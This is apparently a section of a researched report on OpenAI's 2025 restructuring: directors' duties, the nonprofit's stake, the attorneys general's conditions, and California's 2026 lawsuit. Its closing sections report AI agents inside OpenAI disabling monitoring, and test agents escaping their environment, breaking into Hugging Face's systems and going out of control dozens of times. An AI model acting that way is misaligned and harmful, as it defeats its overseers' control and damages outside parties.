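The coalition and its allies described this duty in different ways. The introduction to Wiblin's interview says that PBC directors by default "cannot legally prioritise public interest over profits." The May letter said, more cautiously, that directors "might be required" to choose profit. A month later, Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, wrote only that Delaware law permits a board to choose profit over purpose. That is the safest reading of the statute, which requires directors to balance interests but does not rank them. It also makes the power to elect directors more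 valuable than the May letter suggested, because a nonprofit that chose its directors well would often get the decision it wanted, even though it would have no legal right to that decision.

The last step is that, under 8 Del. C. § 367, only shareholders with a large enough stake, generally at least 2% of the stock, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Neither the public nor an attorney general acting for the public can do so. The coalition found no reported case of a shareholder enforcing a PBC's public benefit in the decade or so since Delaware created the form.

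The nonprofit could partly address this because it would itself be a large shareholder and could sue, and the attorneys general could press it to. But it could only ask a court to make the directors balance the three interests, which is much less than making them put the mission first. Other large investors could also sue, and they would usually have financial reasons to want the directors to favor profit.

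By June, OpenAI had added that the nonprofit would have sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale of the company or a change in its mission. Dorff and Whitmer called the consent rights necessary but far from sufficient, since most decisions about building and releasing AI are neither sales nor changes of mission. They warned that the attorneys general might "find themselves commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment."

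### The remedy in the May letter

The coalition asked the attorneys general to require a certificate of incorporation stating that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, and that every other interest, including shareholders', ranks below it. It did not ask them to forbid a PBC. Delaware allows a certificate to include any provision on directors' powers that does not conflict with state law, so it is not certain that a certificate could override the balancing duty for every decision. The final certificate puts the mission first only for decisions on safety and security.

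The coalition offered OpenAI a choice of two ways to ensure that someone could enforce the duty. One was to give the nonprofit at least the powers it had under the LLC's operating agreement, including the power to dismiss the PBC's executives and directors, and to protect those powers from amendment or dilution. The other was to write into the certificate a separate enforcement system as independent and robust as the attorneys general's existing oversight. Dorff and Whitmer suggested that a commission of AI experts could fill that role.

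The first option was difficult in practice because the operating agreement was secret. The coalition knew only the passages and descriptions that OpenAI had published, so it was asking the attorneys general to match a list of powers it had never seen. Whitmer told Wiblin that OpenAI should make the agreement more transparent. He saw one advantage in a PBC: its certificate is public.

### What the nonprofit's stake is worth

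Price was a secondary test for the coalition, but it mattered because the directors also had a duty to protect the nonprofit's assets. The $30 billion stake that the press reported in January 2025 was 19% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, or 9% of the $340 billion valuation at which it was reportedly raising new money. The final stake was worth $130 billion, or 26% of a $500 billion valuation.

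The nonprofit also received the warrant, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. A tenfold rise in the share price triggers it. That rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, the nonprofit's tax filing listed about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to about $26.8 billion in further shares at the end of 2025. Those rights are probably the warrant. If so, the nonprofit valued the warrant at about a fifth of what it held in equity.

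In exchange, the nonprofit lost its right to all profits above the caps. Each cap limited an investor's return to a set multiple of the investment. OpenAI has not disclosed the current multiples, so nobody outside the company can calculate what the nonprofit gave up. In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain said it could not fully assess the stake without those details and the terms of the warrant.

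The table uses a hypothetical example to show how much depends on the missing numbers. It assumes that the caps limited all investors' claims to $1 trillion in total, and compares the old right to everything above that amount with a flat 26% share. It ignores dilution, the warrant and the nonprofit's small equity stake in the LLC.

| Total value of OpenAI (hypothetical) | Old right: everything above $1 trillion | New stake: 26% |
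|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The old right and the new stake are worth the same when the total value minus $1 trillion equals 26% of the total value, which happens at about $1.35 trillion. With a different cap, the break-even point would still be about 35% above it. The new stake is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is a moderate success, but the old right is far better if OpenAI is the kind of success its founders designed the caps for. At $5 trillion in this example, the warrant would have to be worth $2.7 trillion, more than half the company, to make up the difference.

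OpenAI could reply that it could not have reached the larger values in the table under the old structure, because investors would not have paid for the computing power. Public Citizen used the same point to argue for a higher price. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to about $500 billion in less than two years, and Public Citizen thought this was partly because investors expected the caps to be removed. It proposed that the nonprofit receive at least the difference between $500 billion and OpenAI's value with the caps in place, which it thought might well exceed $100 billion. The method is sensible, but it depends on a valuation of a capped OpenAI that nobody has published.

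The caps were also meant to affect how OpenAI behaved. Altman said in 2021 that with very powerful AI systems, "you do not want an incentive to maximize profit indefinitely." More shares for the nonprofit do not replace that limit, and the coalition feared that the warrant would work against it. The warrant's 15-year deadline gives the nonprofit a financial reason to favor speed when it decides whether a model is safe to release.

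## Enforcing the purpose through the attorneys general

The two attorneys general get their power over OpenAI's nonprofit from different kinds of law. Delaware's attorney general gets it mainly from common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. The attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries in court, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Charles Oberly used the same power as attorney general when he sued over the Kirby foundation.

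In California, Government Code § 12598 gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that charities follow their articles of incorporation, and protecting their assets. The act that contains this section also covers nonprofits formed in other states if they do business or hold assets in California, as the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) notes. In California, "public benefit corporation" means a kind of nonprofit, so the act's use of that term does not make it apply to OpenAI Group PBC.

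How far Bonta could direct a Delaware corporation was debatable. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state where a corporation was formed governs its directors' duties. The petitioners of April 2025 had argued that the doctrine did not apply, and OpenAI did not answer the point in its May letter. The memorandum that Bonta's office and OpenAI signed on October 27, 2025, avoids the problem. Delaware law still governs the nonprofit directors' duties, but OpenAI agreed that a San Francisco court would settle disputes about the memorandum.

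LASST's central point about enforcement is that the attorneys general's authority is "hinged" to the nonprofit, as Whitmer told 80,000 Hours. When the nonprofit managed the LLC, an attorney general could treat almost any business decision as a decision by a charity's directors. Since October 2025, the attorneys general can step in if the nonprofit appoints or keeps PBC directors who undermine the mission, or if the SSC allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. As charity regulators, they have much less authority over the PBC's prices or lobbying.

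### The conditions of October 2025

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Her Statement of No Objection and Bonta's memorandum contain largely the same terms. Most of the memorandum's terms are representations by OpenAI about how the new structure would work. Bonta relied on these representations in agreeing not to object, on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. The memorandum sets no fines for a breach. It can end only if both sides consent in writing.

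Under the most important condition, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests or anything else, when they make decisions on safety and security. The balancing duty still applies to all other decisions, so the condition's effect depends heavily on which decisions count as safety and security. The conditions include everything that members of the SSC do in that role. Rob Wiblin, the host of 80,000 Hours' interview, pointed out that if the committee can decide for itself what safety and security mean, it could constrain releases almost without limit.

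The SSC belongs to the nonprofit. It oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", which should include the testing of unfinished models. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC must also give the committee an effective right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. A board resolution of September 15, 2024 sets out the committee's detailed powers, but it was still secret when Not For Private Gain assessed the deal. Kolter, as chair, may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors.

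The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors through a special class of shares, Class N. As long as the nonprofit holds these shares, the PBC also needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the company or weaken the shares' rights. The nonprofit's board can give up the shares.

Before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights, it must give Bonta 21 days' notice. The notice gives him time to study the proposal, with experts the nonprofit must pay for, and to go to court if he objects, but it does not give him a veto. The list of events that require notice does not mention giving up the Class N shares, but that would presumably count as a change of control.

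OpenAI also agreed to make members of a nonprofit board committee available to meet with Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter. Before October 2025, the attorneys general could ask questions at any time, but neither they nor OpenAI had to follow a schedule.

### Removing a director

Only the nonprofit can appoint PBC directors, and it can also remove them. According to Not For Private Gain's account of the PBC's certificate, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

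The coalition counts the nonprofit's own 26% in this vote. Suppose each share carries one vote and removal requires two-thirds of all shares. If the nonprofit opposes the removal, the required 66.7% must come from the 74% that others hold, which is about 90% of their shares. Other shareholders with just over 7% of the company could then block the removal, and Microsoft, with roughly 27%, could do so alone. If the nonprofit's shares did not count, removal would require two-thirds of the remaining 74%, or about 49% of the company.

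This protection shrinks as OpenAI issues new shares. If the nonprofit held 20% of the company, 83% of the other shares could outvote it, and if it held 10%, 74% could. It would need more than a third of the company to block a removal by itself. Shareholders could use the rule to punish a director they consider too cautious, but they could not take over the board, because the nonprofit would appoint the replacement.

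Conversely, the coalition warned that if the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power of appointment would protect them from large shareholders without advancing the mission. The coalition cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered such powers in February 2025, possibly to fend off a takeover bid from Musk.

### LASST's verdict

In November 2025, LASST and its allies compared the outcome with the old structure and with OpenAI's first plan. The table shows the parts of their comparison that concern control.

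| Feature | LLC, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Management control | None | Approval of safety and security decisions, and power over board seats |
| Oversight by the attorneys general | Yes, through management control | None | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 conditions |
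| Majority-independent board | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Not by default | Yes, through the Charter |

Whitmer thought the outcome was better than the December plan, but said it was harder to call it a great deal compared with the old structure. He said it was easy to call it "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been."

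The coalition most regretted the loss of nonprofit governance of AGI. Microsoft's rights used to exclude AGI but now include it and run to 2032, and Microsoft can develop AGI commercially on its own. The coalition conceded that nonprofit governance of AGI would have been hard to combine with a public share offering.

The table slightly overstates the strength of the stop-and-assist commitment. The memorandum requires the PBC to publish the Charter, which sets out the principles it will use to carry out its mission. 80,000 Hours' summary calls the commitment "binding", but according to the coalition's statement, it would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the PBC's certificate, and it is not. Board independence has a similar weakness, since the PBC's board decides which of its own members are independent.

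The coalition thought the attorneys general might end up doing more oversight, even though they supervise less of the business than before, because they now have specific promises to enforce and meetings at which to ask about them. Jennings had said at the end of October 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom."

### The first year under the conditions

The coalition named five signs that would show within a year whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously: directors who kept their two roles apart, a new independent director with relevant expertise, a separate chief executive for the nonprofit, staff for the SSC, and more openness. The conditions of OpenAI's agreement require only some of these changes, so OpenAI could meet them and still disappoint the coalition.

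OpenAI did best on the new director. On September 9, 2026, it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board only. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October, dismissed this as the bare minimum and a public relations move, since it came seven weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices. The timing does look defensive, but Christiano has the expertise the coalition had asked for.

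The appointment met Delaware's condition, which requires that two directors, including the SSC's chair, not sit on the PBC's board. It may not have met California's, which requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the directors at that time should have left the PBC's board, and appointing a newcomer would not be enough. The critics accepted that OpenAI had complied, and that is the more natural conclusion, since both conditions seem to have the same aim.

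There was less progress on divided loyalties. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on the PBC's board as well, including two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026. The conditions require annual training for these directors, but the PBC's compliance chief helps give it.

The report card also lists deals in which OpenAI's leaders have a personal financial stake. About two months after the restructuring, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. D'Angelo was one of the SSC's four members in November 2025. A personal stake in a supplier is a different problem from a divided duty to two boards, and training on each board's duties is unlikely to solve it.

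The memorandum does not require the nonprofit to have a separate chief executive. The coalition wanted someone independent of the PBC, which would rule out Altman. As of November 2025, OpenAI had not said who would get the job.

The SSC had four part-time volunteers and no permanent staff at that time. The report card claims that the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly, but the memorandum contains no such duty. It gives the nonprofit a right to free services and staff from the PBC, and if the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. A committee without staff would therefore be the nonprofit's choice. An attorney general could challenge that choice as a breach of the directors' duty of care, which is harder to prove than a broken promise.

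OpenAI dropped safety from a mission statement, not from its legal mission, so the critics' complaint that it "removed safety from its mission" also needs correcting. The memorandum keeps the legal mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate, which still refers to safe development. The report card's point that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams over about two years, including the team responsible for preparing for severe risks, is better supported.

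OpenAI has been more open about accidents than about governance. During 2026 it published technical and independent reports on its models' misbehavior and disclosed that agents working inside the company had disabled monitoring. The coalition had instead asked for the terms of the nonprofit's warrant, the secret resolution on the SSC's powers, and an explanation of how OpenAI would carry out the stop-and-assist commitment. The planned share offering may reveal the warrant's terms, because a company selling shares to the public has to tell buyers about large claims on its stock.

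The offering has also given critics a reason to press Bonta. The Economic Security Project published a call for him to "revisit his agreement with OpenAI" and check whether the nonprofit was keeping its commitments. He cannot rewrite the agreement alone, but he reserved all his rights when he signed it and can sue to enforce it. An ordinary share offering would dilute the nonprofit's 26% stake, but it would probably not trigger the 21-day notice, since it need not change control of the PBC or the rights of the Class N shares.

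### California's suit of November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 16 he sued both the nonprofit and the PBC in San Francisco.

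The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its caption. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, a condition that harms or endangers the community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls on its tests while knowing that its models were dangerous and its safeguards inadequate. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices.

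Neither law is charity law, and Bonta's opening summary of his case does not mention the charitable purpose or the 2025 conditions. A claim under § 17200 can be based on violations of other laws, so he could in principle base one on charity law. But he presents OpenAI as having the same responsibilities as "any business", which is nearly the opposite of the coalition's theory. He names the nonprofit as a defendant, but in the summary he treats it and the PBC as one and does not accuse its directors or the SSC of failing to supervise the company.

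Charity law would have suited the facts in some ways. The incident happened during model development, which the SSC oversees, and the PBC's directors had to put the mission first in any decision about the safety of the tests. But to win on that basis, Bonta would have had to show what the committee and the directors knew, and why they acted as they did. He says OpenAI has refused to give him a full account even of the incidents. It answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", the complaint alleges, though it admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The quarterly meetings were supposed to give his office timely information about OpenAI's operations. His use of subpoenas suggests that the meetings did not give him enough.

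OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office.

The case also qualifies LASST's central point. Bonta dealt with the PBC directly, using powers he has over any company in California. He would have had those powers even if the nonprofit had given up all control, but he would have lost the power to supervise the nonprofit's decisions before anyone had been deceived or endangered.

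LASST's own suits of autumn 2026, including the November suit against OpenAI and other AI developers, rest on computer-crime and unfair-competition law and do not use charity law either. An advocacy group generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose, because the law leaves that to the attorney general and to insiders such as the charity's directors. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property, and they cannot collect the civil penalties that Bonta is seeking.
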